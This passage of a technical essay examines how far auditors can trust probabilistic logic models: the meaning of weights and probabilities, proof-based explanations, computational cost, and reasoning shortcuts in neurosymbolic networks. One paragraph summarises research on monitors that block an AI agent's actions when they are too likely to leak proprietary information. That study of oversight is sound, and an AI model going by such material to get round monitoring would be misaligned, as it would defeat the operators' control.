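The 0.3 in ProbLog is the chance that one ringing alarm makes "fire" true by itself, however many alarms there are and whatever else is in the program. If the program had another cause of fire with probability 0.2, the probability of fire with one ringing alarm would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, but the chance that the alarm makes "fire" true by itself would still be 0.3.

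The weight of 0.5 has no such meaning. Richardson and Domingos describe a weight as the log odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". They add that other things usually can't be equal, because formulas share parts, so weights don't correspond one-to-one with probabilities. In the table, the chance of fire after one alarm is either 62% or 8% with the same weight, depending on a formula that doesn't mention alarms. This is normal, since Richardson and Domingos found it useful in practice to add such a formula for every predicate.

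Probabilities of *answers*, such as the 0.97, depend on the whole model and on the number of objects in both languages.

A weight can even mislead a reader about the direction of an effect. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2015), in *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic*, give this example, in which the infinite weight marks a rule without exceptions:

```
infinite   antarctic_bird(X) implies bird(X)
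10         bird(X) implies flies(X)
5          antarctic_bird(X) implies NOT flies(X)
```

The model gives an Antarctic bird a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−5)), or 99.3%, of flying, because flying satisfies the formula with weight 10 and violates the one with weight 5. The last line only makes Antarctic birds slightly less likely to fly than other birds, but someone who read that line alone would expect the model to predict that they don't fly. The previous section's decision lists had a similar problem, but a reader could find which rule prevailed by going down the list, whereas here the reader has to add up weights.

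### When the number of objects changes

People often fit a model on a small set of data and use it on a larger one. Mittal, Bhardwaj and Gogate (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, point out that most methods for learning Markov logic weights ignore the size of the data, and that the weights often produce extreme probabilities on data of a different size. *Fast Learning of Relational Dependency Networks* illustrates the cause with a model that predicts the genre of the film *Fargo*. The country of origin counts once, but if the film has 70 actresses, the feature "has a female actor" counts 70 times and far outweighs the country. A learner can compensate by giving actresses a smaller weight, but a weight that suits 70 actresses will be too small for three.

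The probabilities that a weight produces can also change with the number of people in the model. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models* (Weitkämper, 2021) gives the formula "P implies R(x)" as an example. Let P mean that there is an epidemic and R(x) that person x is ill, and let the weight be 2. With one person in the model, the probability of an epidemic is 0.36. With ten people, it is 0.003, although the weight is the same and no evidence has been added. This happens because a world without an epidemic satisfies the formula for everybody, while a world with one can violate it once per person, so an epidemic becomes less probable with each person added. Once its probability is negligible, each person is ill with probability close to one half, whatever the positive weight. A weight learned from a household would therefore have almost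 no effect on the answers for a town.

To fix this, Mittal and colleagues divide each weight by a factor that grows with the number of objects. For the fire rule, that factor is the number of alarms in the building. If all of them ring, the probability of fire is 0.62 whether there is one alarm or ten, and if one out of ten rings, it is 0.51. The weight now measures the effect of the proportion of alarms that ring, rather than the number. Weitkämper argues that the appropriate choice depends on the application. For instance, a scaled model is ideal when the training data are a random sample of the full data. But he also shows that scaling doesn't always help. In the epidemic example, it makes the probability of an epidemic depend on the weight again, but each person's chance of illness still tends to one half. Scaling does work in general for relational logistic regression, a relative of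 Markov logic in which influence runs only from causes to effects.

Koponen (2025) proves in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* that raising a rule's weight and enlarging the group it applies to can have opposite effects on the probability that everyone obeys it. One such rule is, roughly, that nobody has two friends. Raising its weight pushes that probability towards 1 in a group of fixed size, but at any fixed weight, however high, enlarging the group pushes it towards 0. This is partly common sense, because someone in a large enough group will break any rule that allows exceptions. Still, a reader who took a high weight to mean that the rule practically never fails would be wrong about a large group.

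Most of these results describe what happens as the number of objects goes to infinity, and they don't give the size at which the problem starts. In the epidemic example, it starts with fewer than ten people. In other models, it may never matter in practice. Koponen identifies a simple class of models, with a single property and no relations, in which the weights do determine the behaviour of large groups in a predictable way.

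ProbLog has this problem too, but less severely. Koponen cites fairly general results that probabilities converge as the domain grows in models where influence runs one way, including probabilistic logic programs, and thinks such models seem better suited to transferring what they have learned. But a probability can converge to the wrong value. In the fire example it converges to 1, which is useless for a building where most alarms are false. Markov logic's flexibility is also useful for some problems. For example, whether one person has flu both depends on and affects how many others have it. Koponen shows that Markov logic can express this mutual dependence using only the property "has flu", while lifted Bayesian networks, one of the standard one-way models, can't.

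### Different numbers that fit the same data

Even a number with a clear definition may not be the only one that fits the data. In the first section's program, Ann was infected with probability 0.3 and an infected person was ill with probability 0.5, so she was ill with probability 0.15. If the records show who was ill but not who was infected, a 0.5 probability of infection and a 0.3 probability of illness once infected would fit equally well, as would 0.15 and 1. An epidemiologist would want to know which pair was right, because they imply very different infection rates, but these records aren't enough to tell.

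Something similar happens in Markov logic when the training data lack variety. Suppose every building in the data had exactly ten ringing alarms. The fire rule with weight 0.5 gives each building a total of 5 in favour of fire. The same rule with weight 0.2, plus a separate formula "fire" with weight 3, also gives a total of 5. Both models therefore put the probability of fire at 99.3%, and no amount of such data can separate them. But for a building with one ringing alarm, the first model gives 62% and the second 96%. Richardson and Domingos say that the probabilities of all the formulas collectively determine the weights, but this can hold only if the data distinguish the formulas.

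When the data leave the choice of weights open, a setting in the learning program determines them. Learners usually add a *prior*, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and the user sets its strength. Fierens and colleagues trained Alchemy, a Markov logic system, to classify university web pages, once with its default prior and once with a much stronger one that its developers recommended. They scored the results by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the true answers higher probabilities. The stronger prior cut the score from 3,479 to 784 on the pages from Wisconsin, and from 1,603 to 613 on those from Cornell. Both runs used the same formulas and training data, so an audit of Alchemy's weights is partly a check on the prior that the user chose.

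Sets of weights can also be practically indistinguishable in training and behave quite differently on larger populations. *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies models with one property and one relation, such as people who may be vaccinated and may know each other. It keeps the formulas fixed and changes the weights by arbitrarily small amounts. Depending on the change, as the population grows, the probability of every statement in first-order logic goes to 0 or 1, or some probabilities settle at values in between, or at least one never settles. On a small population, such a change would alter the probabilities by next to nothing, so no ordinary amount of data would reveal which kind of model the learner had found. Scaling the weights by the size of the population removes the problem for these models, but then the weights no longer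 matter in the limit.

Tousinejad and Koponen can efficiently determine which case a given model falls into, so a program could warn an auditor. Their method applies only to a restricted class of formulas, and they doubt that a reasonably simple general theory exists. A cruder check, available for any learner, is for the auditor to ask for the model to be retrained with a different prior and with data sets of other sizes, and to distrust any number that changes a lot.

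### Showing the reader proofs

Nobody can read a million worlds, so the natural thing to show a reader is a *proof*, a set of facts from which the answer follows. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines the probability of a proof as the probability that all the facts in it are true, whatever the other facts are. John's call has two proofs:

- There is an earthquake and John hears the alarm: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
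- There is a burglary and John hears the alarm: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

These add up to 0.21, which is more than the correct 0.196, because a night with both a burglary and an earthquake is counted twice. The most probable proof covers 71% of the answer's probability. A householder who saw only that proof would conclude that there had been an earthquake, even though the probability of a burglary, given that John has called, is 36%.

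A single proof accounts for much less of an answer's probability when the answer has many weak supports. With ten ringing alarms, "fire" has ten proofs with probability 0.3 each, and its total probability is 0.97. Three of these proofs together account for 0.66, and five account for 0.83. The proofs shown always give a lower limit on the answer's probability, since further proofs can only add worlds where the answer is true.

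In large learned programs, many facts and rules each lend only weak support to an answer. Fierens and colleagues learned a ProbLog program for the university web pages that was too big for exact computation, so before testing it they removed every fact with a learned probability below 0.05. This was a reasonable shortcut, but small probabilities can combine into a large one. Twenty independent causes with probability 0.04 each make an answer 56% probable, and removing them all would reduce that to zero. A reader who skips the small numbers risks the same error, for example in the knowledge-graph models described earlier, where dozens of rules can bear on one query.

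The *most probable world* is another candidate, and many applications of Markov logic use only this, according to Kuželka and colleagues. It describes one way things could be in full, so it includes irrelevant details. For John's call, the most probable world has probability 0.0882 and includes Mary hearing the alarm too. It can also mislead. With ten ringing alarms, the ProbLog program has 1,024 worlds, and the most probable, at 0.028, is the one in which all ten chances fail. It is also the only world without a fire.

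Markov logic doesn't produce proofs of this kind, so Kuželka and colleagues propose translating its models into formulas ranked by certainty. When the facts of a case contradict some of the formulas, the reader ignores the least certain ones, up to the level where the contradiction disappears, and applies ordinary logic to the rest. For the Antarctic bird, this means ignoring "Antarctic birds don't fly" and keeping "birds fly", which gives the same result as the most probable world. A reader can follow this without adding any weights. However, a translation that works for every possible case may be exponentially larger than the original. Kuželka and colleagues get compact translations by restricting the cases, for example to those with only a few known facts.

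A proof or a ranked list is useful for explaining one output if the answer's total probability is shown next to it. A reader who sees "0.30 of 0.97" knows that most of the reasons are missing. However, showing the total requires computing it.

### What an exact answer costs

Computing the exact probability is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Having many possible worlds doesn't by itself make the computation hard. The ten alarms have 1,024 worlds, but $1 - 0.7^{10}$ takes only ten arithmetic operations. ProbLog systems try to find shortcuts like this automatically by turning the program into a Boolean formula and compiling that into a circuit of sums and products. The circuit can return probabilities in time proportional to its size, but its size can grow exponentially.

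Fierens and colleagues' experiments show how soon this can happen. One of their programs has two rules, which define a path as either one link or a link followed by a path:

```
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

The links form a square grid running right, down and diagonally, and each exists with probability 0.5. The task is to compute the probability that a path connects two points on the grid's main diagonal. Their system, ProbLog2, took 110 seconds on average when the points were 10 steps apart. Within the five-minute limit, it finished only half of the attempts at 11 steps and none from 12 steps on. The older ProbLog system had stopped at 6 steps. Reading the proofs doesn't help much here either, because at 10 steps there are 8,097,453 possible paths, and the most probable one, straight down the diagonal, exists with probability under 0.1%.

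Exact answers were feasible for at most 18 web pages at a time. Loops in the rules, such as when linked pages influence each other's classification, made the formulas especially large. Leaving out inactive rules shrank the programs by only 17% on average but sometimes shrank the resulting formulas by 90%.

These figures are from 2013, and methods have improved. Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that probabilistic logic can't scale, and list several ways to scale it, including sampling, circuits that run on graphics processors, and neural networks trained to imitate the exact computation. For an audit, the *anytime* methods on their list are probably the most useful. These keep guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability and narrow the gap for as long as the user lets them run. An auditor checking that an event's probability is below 1% can stop as soon as the upper limit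 falls below 1%. Ordinary sampling gives no such guarantee and is inefficient for rare events, since a one-in-a-million event turns up about once in a million samples.

### Probabilities that people can check one at a time

The case for probabilistic logic programs rests on their local numbers. If each probability describes one independent mechanism, a person can check it without understanding the rest of the model. The fire rule was a poor example because it pointed the wrong way. A program that follows the causes might look like this:

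```
0.01 :: fire.
0.05 :: toast_burns.
smoke :- fire.
smoke :- toast_burns.
0.9 :: rings(A) :- detector(A), smoke.
```

The fire service can estimate how often such buildings catch fire on a given day, the residents can estimate how often they burn toast, and the manufacturer can test the detectors, all without seeing the other numbers. The program also gives sensible results when the number of alarms changes. If one detector rings, the probability of a fire is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%. If ten out of ten ring, it is still 17%, because they are all reacting to the same smoke, whereas the earlier rule gave 97%.

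Learning can recover a program's probabilities under favourable conditions. Fierens and colleagues generated data from a known program about smoking among friends and had their learner estimate its probabilities. As the number of examples rose towards 200, the error approached zero, whatever the number of people in the network. The error stayed small when the learner saw only part of each example, although it grew as more was hidden. But the learner had the correct rules from the start, and the data came from a program whose facts really were independent, advantages that real data do not offer.

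Checking a local probability also requires separating the effect of one cause from the effects of others. In the program with another cause of fire, there was a fire 44% of the time when one alarm rang, so an auditor who only counted those cases might wrongly change the alarm's 0.3 to 0.44. In DeepProbLog, a neural network computes some of the probabilities anew for each input, so those probabilities have no fixed value to check.

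Markov logic has a partial substitute. Richardson and Domingos suggest setting weights by writing down how often each formula should hold and then learning weights that reproduce those frequencies. An auditor can do the reverse and compute each formula's probability from the model, which experts can judge. The comparison has to use new data or an expert's own estimate, because exact maximum-likelihood training makes each formula hold as often in the model as in the training data, so a comparison with the training data would automatically succeed.

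Checking each probability separately does not test whether the events are independent, an assumption that has no number of its own in the program. Suppose two filters each miss a confidential document once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, both miss the same document once in 10,000 times. If they fail on the same documents, both miss once in 100 times. An auditor could confirm both failure rates exactly and still be wrong about the combined risk by a factor of 100. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, because rules can express dependence through a shared cause, as "smoke" does above. To write such rules, someone must first identify the shared cause.

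*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming independence. It studies monitors that block an AI agent's actions when they are too likely to break a security rule, such as a ban on sending out proprietary information. In one example, a classifier estimates that two messages mention a protected company with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. If these are independent, the probability that at least one message mentions the company is 0.59. Without that assumption, it lies between 0.45 and 0.70, and a cautious monitor uses 0.70. Computing such limits exactly takes exponential effort, so the paper uses a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understates it.

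The individual probabilities come from ordinary testing, with a margin for chance. For example, if a tool fails in none of 300 independent trials, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This is close to the ideal, in which people can check each number separately, but the trials have to resemble the conditions of use, including anything an attacker might do.

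Limits that hold under any dependence may be too wide to use. For ten ringing alarms under the original fire rule, they run from 0.30 to 1. That range still shows an auditor how much of the 0.97 came from assuming that the alarms were independent.

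## Checking that predicates mean what their names say

An auditor who trusts every number in a program still has to know what its predicates refer to. Here are three rules for a self-driving car:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
go   :- green_light, not stop.
```

And here are the same rules under other names:

```
p1 :- p2.
p1 :- p3.
p4 :- p5, not p1.
```

A computer runs both versions in the same way, and a reader of the renamed one can still work out p1 and p4 from the values of p2, p3 and p5. Trying all eight combinations shows that p1 and p4 are never both true, and that neither is true when p2, p3 and p5 are all false. But the reader needs the original names to see that, in that last case, the traffic lights at a junction have failed and the car has no instruction either to stop or to go. The reader also needs them to notice that the rules ignore cyclists.

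The renaming therefore rules out only two of the reader's four jobs described earlier: explaining an output and comparing the model with the world. Both depend on names, and nothing in the program makes the names accurate, so a variable called "pedestrian" may not detect pedestrians. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about suggestive names in 1976, and his warning also applies to learned rules.

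Renaming also shows that p2 and p3 do the same job, which the original names obscure. Exchanging them would leave the program's behaviour unchanged. This symmetry becomes a problem when a neural network has to learn what p2 and p3 mean.

### Input features that nobody can name

Some rules are hard to interpret because their inputs are hard to interpret. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) discusses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Programs usually compress these lists, and the resulting dimensions often match no human category. In one model, the dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight is most strongly associated with "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search". A rule such as "if dimension 12 is above 0.4, then approve"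 would be short and easy to simulate, but nobody could tell whether it was sensible.

To test whether a dimension has a nameable meaning, researchers show people its five top-scoring words plus an intruder and ask them to find the intruder. Given "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet", people see that the category is parts of a house and pick out "quickly". An auditor could test a predicate the same way, by mixing one case where it is false with five where it is true. However, the word test uses only the top-scoring words, so a dimension can pass and still behave oddly for words with middling scores.

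A person can also remove the words that don't fit each dimension's category by hand. Silva and colleagues point out that the researcher who proposed this did not study whether it is feasible, and that it could take too much work for large collections of text.

Ordinary words can also mean different things to different readers. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) used a decision tree from a forestry database that identifies plants by the edge, shape and texture of their leaves. When they asked people to judge these features from photographs, agreement on texture was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.32 for edge and 0.34 for shape. An AI model had already got these photographs wrong, so agreement on typical leaves may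 be higher. Still, two people who read "glossy" in a rule may picture different leaves. Before trusting such a word, an auditor should have two people label the same cases independently.

### Predicates that the learner invents

An invented predicate in a logic program has no name, but it does have a definition:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- inv1(X, Z), inv1(Z, Y).
inv1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
inv1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
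```

The predicate inv1 clearly means "parent", and its definition is the only safe basis for that name. Suppose the training data contained only grandmothers on the mother's side, so the learner produced the line about mothers but not the one about fathers. Someone who named inv1 from its use in "grandparent" would still call it "parent", and the name would hide the mistake.

Recovering a predicate's meaning this way is harder in deeply nested programs, where a predicate ten levels up can unfold into 1,024 basic conditions if each definition refers to two others. Language models can suggest names for such predicates, but a person or program still has to check each name against the definition.

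### Neural predicates

Neural predicates have the opposite problem: their names are clear, but they have no readable definition. The designer chooses the name before training, and the network then learns when the predicate is true. In DeepProbLog's digit-addition task, each training example consists only of two images of digits and the sum of those digits. Training adjusts the network to predict the sums correctly, but the individual images are not labeled, so there is no direct check that the output named "4" corresponds to images of a 4.

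The need to check that a predicate's meaning matches its name is easy to overlook. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) describes a common belief that learned concepts are easier to understand because they comply with human knowledge. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people expect names and meanings to match because they do in ordinary logic programming.

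The overview gives a toy case with two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, which would make both sums right and all four digits wrong. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are reasoning shortcuts.

The driving system described earlier, which reads pedestrians as red lights, has the same fault (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*). Its rules treat the two alike, so training does not penalize the network for confusing them. Marra and colleagues discuss the same example and add a version of digit addition with three images and no known sums, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every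 image as 0 always meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

A single example with a known sum of 8 would expose the all-zeros network. The driving system is harder to expose because its training data already include the correct action for every scene, and it gets those actions right.

### Why correct answers don't reveal the fault

The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues also shows how to count shortcuts. Write $g$ for the true concepts in a scene, $\beta$ for the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ for a way of misreading, or correctly reading, the concepts. Then

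$$\text{shortcuts} = \big(\text{number of } \alpha \text{ with } \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big) - 1$$

The 1 stands for the correct reading. The formula assumes that each scene has definite concepts and one right answer, and that the network reads the same concepts in the same way every time.

The stopping rule covers four situations: only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. When neither is present, the network has to report neither, or the car would stop. In each of the other three situations, it can report "pedestrian", "red light" or both, since all of these make the car stop. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. All 27 produce the same actions in all four situations, so testing the car's actions on more examples can't distinguish them.

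The 2023 study also tested whether networks learn the possible shortcuts, which a count alone can't show. It trained three systems on tasks where the data covered every combination of concepts. The systems were DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the last two of which penalise a network for breaking the rules. When the task was to say whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, all the runs that fitted the data almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. In digit addition, 83% to 100% of such runs had learned one, depending on the system.

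When Marconato and colleagues forced the network to read each bit or digit separately, the figure dropped to zero for every system. This works for addition because two images of a 4 have the sum 8, and a network that reads both images the same way can only get that sum by reading each as 4. Separate reading doesn't help with every rule. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network can swap 0 and 1 throughout and always be right.

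Predicates can also take on the wrong meaning when the training data leave out too many combinations. Another experiment used 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits for training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Semantic Loss then had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but only 0.2 for identifying the digits.

The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Shortcuts explain only part of that gap, because a network trained on the concept labels scored only 60.3 for concepts. Some of the labels were poor, especially those needed for turning left. But the concept score was about 20 points lower when training relied on actions alone, and DeepProbLog's actions always complied with the safety rules.

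The rules can also be at fault. Stein and colleagues studied questions about family relationships where the program couldn't derive the right answer from the facts in the text. A trained network got one such question right by wrongly labelling Benjamin as the son of Timothy. In an ordinary reasoning shortcut, the correct symbols would also give the right answer, but here only wrong symbols did, so training on right answers pushed the network towards them. Stein and colleagues call both kinds of error "symbol hallucination".

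An audit depends on predicates meaning what their names say. A solver might prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would apply to whatever the network treats as a pedestrian. As Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview, this doesn't matter to someone who only needs accurate actions that obey the rules.

### Detecting shortcuts

Before anyone trains a network, a tool called countrss can turn the counting formula into a logical one and estimate how many solutions it has. The tool assumes that the network reads each concept separately, because the problem is otherwise far too large for current solvers. An auditor can treat a high count as a warning, though a network may still have learned the right meanings.

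*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines instead whether the rules allow any reading except the intended one. In its main example, a network must match four outputs to four digits using facts about the digits' sums, but all of those facts still hold if 1 and 2 are swapped. A quick preliminary test is to look for such swaps. Finding one proves that the rules are ambiguous, but rules that pass the test may still be ambiguous, since a rotation of three digits might fit. A full procedure from the same line of work, described in the overview, uses a logic solver to establish whether the intended reading is the only one.

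The most effective way to check a particular network is to compare its concepts with human labels. A table of true against reported concepts will show whether "red light" fires for pedestrians. The auditor should choose scenes where only one of the two concepts is present, such as those with a pedestrian and no red light. If the network confuses the two completely, a few dozen such scenes will reveal it. Summary figures are riskier. One measure detects when a network merges different concepts into one, but not when it swaps 0 and 1, because they remain distinct.

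Without labels, an auditor can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If two accurate networks disagree about which scenes contain a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as Marconato and colleagues note, the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Remedies and their costs

The direct way to make predicates match their names is to label the concepts in the training data. Concept bottleneck models use such labels to learn to predict human-defined concepts, then base their answers on those predictions. On BDD-OIA, adding concept labels to DeepProbLog raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. A concept-based model from another group scored 62.1 for concepts and 70.8 for actions, but it also used concepts it had learned without labels, so the named concepts don't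 fully explain its decisions.

Labels are expensive, and they may not be enough. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut means labelling every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152. The experiment with 16 pairs of digits shows how erratic partial measures can be. These are the F1 scores for the digits, out of 100:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
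|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels, and reconstructing the image from the concepts | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels, and a push to use all digits equally often | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All of these | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single addition solved the problem, and the combination that worked best for Semantic Loss did almost nothing for the other two systems.

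An option that takes less work is to label a few typical examples of each concept and make the network classify new inputs by their similarity to these. In theory, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form clearly separate clusters. It worked on digits and on artificial scenes of simple shapes, but not on the BDD-OIA driving task. The overview lists ten remedies. Four have failed to remove every shortcut from the driving task, and researchers have not tried the other six on it.

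An expert can add rules that distinguish predicates the existing rules treat alike. Suppose a new rule forbids a light from being red and green at once. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. This method needs no labels, but it does need an expert who can spot the ambiguity and training scenes in which it shows up. It also isn't always possible, since changing the rule of addition, for example, would change the task.

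Training on several tasks at once has a similar effect. In the toy case, 60 readings give the right sums. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. If it must predict the product instead of the comparison, 4 remain, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. (The overview states that sums and products together leave only the correct reading, but this overlooks these exchanges.) With all three tasks, only the correct reading remains.

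In the 2023 experiments, training on sums alone gave digit scores of practically zero, while training on sums and products together gave scores of 98 to nearly 100. Adding tasks this way requires someone to find suitable ones and collect the answers.

Because the concepts have names, a user who sees "red light" next to a picture of a pedestrian can correct it, and the developers can retrain the network on the correction. The internal units of an ordinary neural network give a user nothing comparable to correct. But somebody must look at the inputs case by case, and Marra and colleagues point out that users have to understand the concepts. Feedback on the car's behaviour alone won't correct the mislabelled concept, since the car already stops when it should.

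Some concept bottleneck models avoid manual labelling by using pretrained language and vision models to propose concepts and match them to inputs. According to Marra and colleagues, this can carry over the pretrained models' mistakes about meaning. The overview raises the same concern about using such models as labellers.

Stein and colleagues go further by replacing the trained network with a general-purpose model, which they prompt to report the symbols in an image or text. An ordinary program then does the reasoning. The model has already learned how people use words like "serrated", so there is less room for those words to take on private meanings. The best prompted system beat the best trained one on two of five standard tasks, by 39 percentage points on family relationships and 15 on questions about scenes of simple objects. It did worse by 11 to 31 points on the other three, which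 were adding digits, handwritten arithmetic and identifying leaves. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well out of date, and larger models were already narrowing most of the gaps.

Some of the trained system's lead also came from reaching correct answers through wrong features. Stein and colleagues looked at leaves that it identified correctly and the prompted system did not, and people confirmed its reported features in only 16% of cases. The figure was 14% for scenes of simple objects and zero for family relationships. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the trained system is right for the wrong reason overall. But they show that switching to symbols with their ordinary meanings can lower accuracy without making the model worse at interpreting its inputs.

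### A large world model without labels

The safety proposals described earlier would need far larger vocabularies than these. A learned symbolic world model with 100,000 predicates, all with names like p48211, might not be any clearer than a neural network.

To help check what p48211 means, a program could list every rule that mentions it, and a solver could prove things about it. Knowing what some predicates mean can also help identify others. For example, knowing what "mother" and "father" mean was enough to work out inv1. In the toy addition case, an example in which two images of a 5 sum to 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and the example in which a 5 and a 4 sum to 9 then fixes the meaning of 4.

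But a reader can infer new labels from known ones only where the rules leave a single possibility. In the renamed driving program, learning that p1 means "stop" and p4 means "go" still leaves p2 and p3 interchangeable. Someone would have to examine what each responds to, as researchers do with a unit in a neural network. If the only predicates with known meanings were the pixels of a camera image, the definition of "pedestrian" could run to many thousands of conditions. Some predicates might also match no human concept, like the dimension that "pear" shares with "government".

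Labelling 100,000 predicates at ten minutes each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A language model could do it much faster, but the auditor would then have to check its labels against real cases, just as with neural predicates. It would be safer to choose a vocabulary of tested concepts before training and restrict the learner to it. However, the model couldn't then express concepts outside that vocabulary, and a safety argument may depend on one of them.

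## Testing whether people understand the model

Counting rules and checking names can show that a model is likely to be hard to read, but finding out whether people understand it requires testing them. Researchers have mostly tested students or paid online participants on small models.

### Understanding as a measured quantity

The standard measure for logic programs resembles a school reading test, in which a child studies a passage and then answers questions about it. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight". For a group of people $S$ and a program $P$:

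$$C(S,P) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{\text{new cases that } s \text{ classifies correctly}}{\text{new cases that } s \text{ sees}}$$

A value of 0.8 means that members of the group get 80% of new cases right on average. The value depends on both the program and the group, so the same program can score 0.95 with programmers and 0.6 with doctors.

This measures how well people predict outputs, which is only one of the four jobs described earlier. Someone can score 100% on a program whose rules are false, because the test compares their answers with the program's outputs, not with the facts. Because people must answer "without further sight" of the program, the test also partly measures memory, whereas an auditor would normally have the model open. Schmid and colleagues relaxed this condition in their own trial by showing the program again on the page with the first question.

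### Programs about family relations

The trial involved 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student studied four programs that defined a family relation under the anonymous name p. Some students saw the predicates "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw q1 and q2. Half of each student's programs also used an invented predicate, p1, which meant "parent".

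For great-grandparents, the version without p1 needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. These are two of them, with the variables renamed:

```
p(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), father(C,D).
p(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), mother(C,D).
```

With p1, three rules are enough. Two of them define p1 as "mother or father", like inv1 in the previous section, and the third uses it three times:

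```
p(A,D) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
```

Students used a family tree to answer seven questions about each program. Five asked whether p held between two named people, and two asked which people it held for. Random guessing would get about three of the seven right. The average scores below combine the group averages that Schmid and colleagues give.

| Relation | Rules without p1 | Rules with p1 | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
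|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 of 78 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 of 78 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 of 78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 of 78 |

Students did best on the relation with the longest program and worst on "ancestor", which is short but recursive (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so length doesn't explain these scores. Order may have contributed, because everyone saw the programs in the order of the table. The students had had some practice by the third program and may have been tired by the fourth.

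Students who could name a relation understood it much better. On "ancestor", students who named it correctly averaged 5.75, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08, about what guessing would produce. But asking students to think of a name before answering the questions didn't generally raise their scores, so a correct name may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it. Some students called the grandparent relation "grandfather", and some called the ancestor relation "related". In an audit, they would have been checking a different claim from the one in the program.

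Familiar predicate names were associated with higher scores on all four programs, though the effect was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The invented predicate shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but it seemed to help only students who saw q1 and q2 and had to answer the questions before naming anything. Even for those students, the evidence was weak (p = 0.09).

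The readers' background made a large difference. In a pilot at Imperial College London, 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well tried the same four programs. Thirteen answered every question correctly, and the exercise took about 20 minutes.

The 2018 demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion came from a follow-up with 43 other Osnabrück students. The criterion requires a program to teach people something they can't learn from the data alone. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about imaginary chemicals. Twenty-two students first saw only examples, and one of them worked out the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on the questions, presumably because many chose "don't know". After they saw the four rules an ILP system had learned, their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.3.

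This is good evidence that a short learned program can tell people something useful. But the program had only four rules, the readers knew Prolog, and without the program they had almost no information. Since the chemistry was imaginary, nobody could have noticed if the rules had been false.

### Longer rule sets or more concepts

Researchers who want a readable rule set have to decide what to keep small. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested three candidates on crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Then they varied these features:

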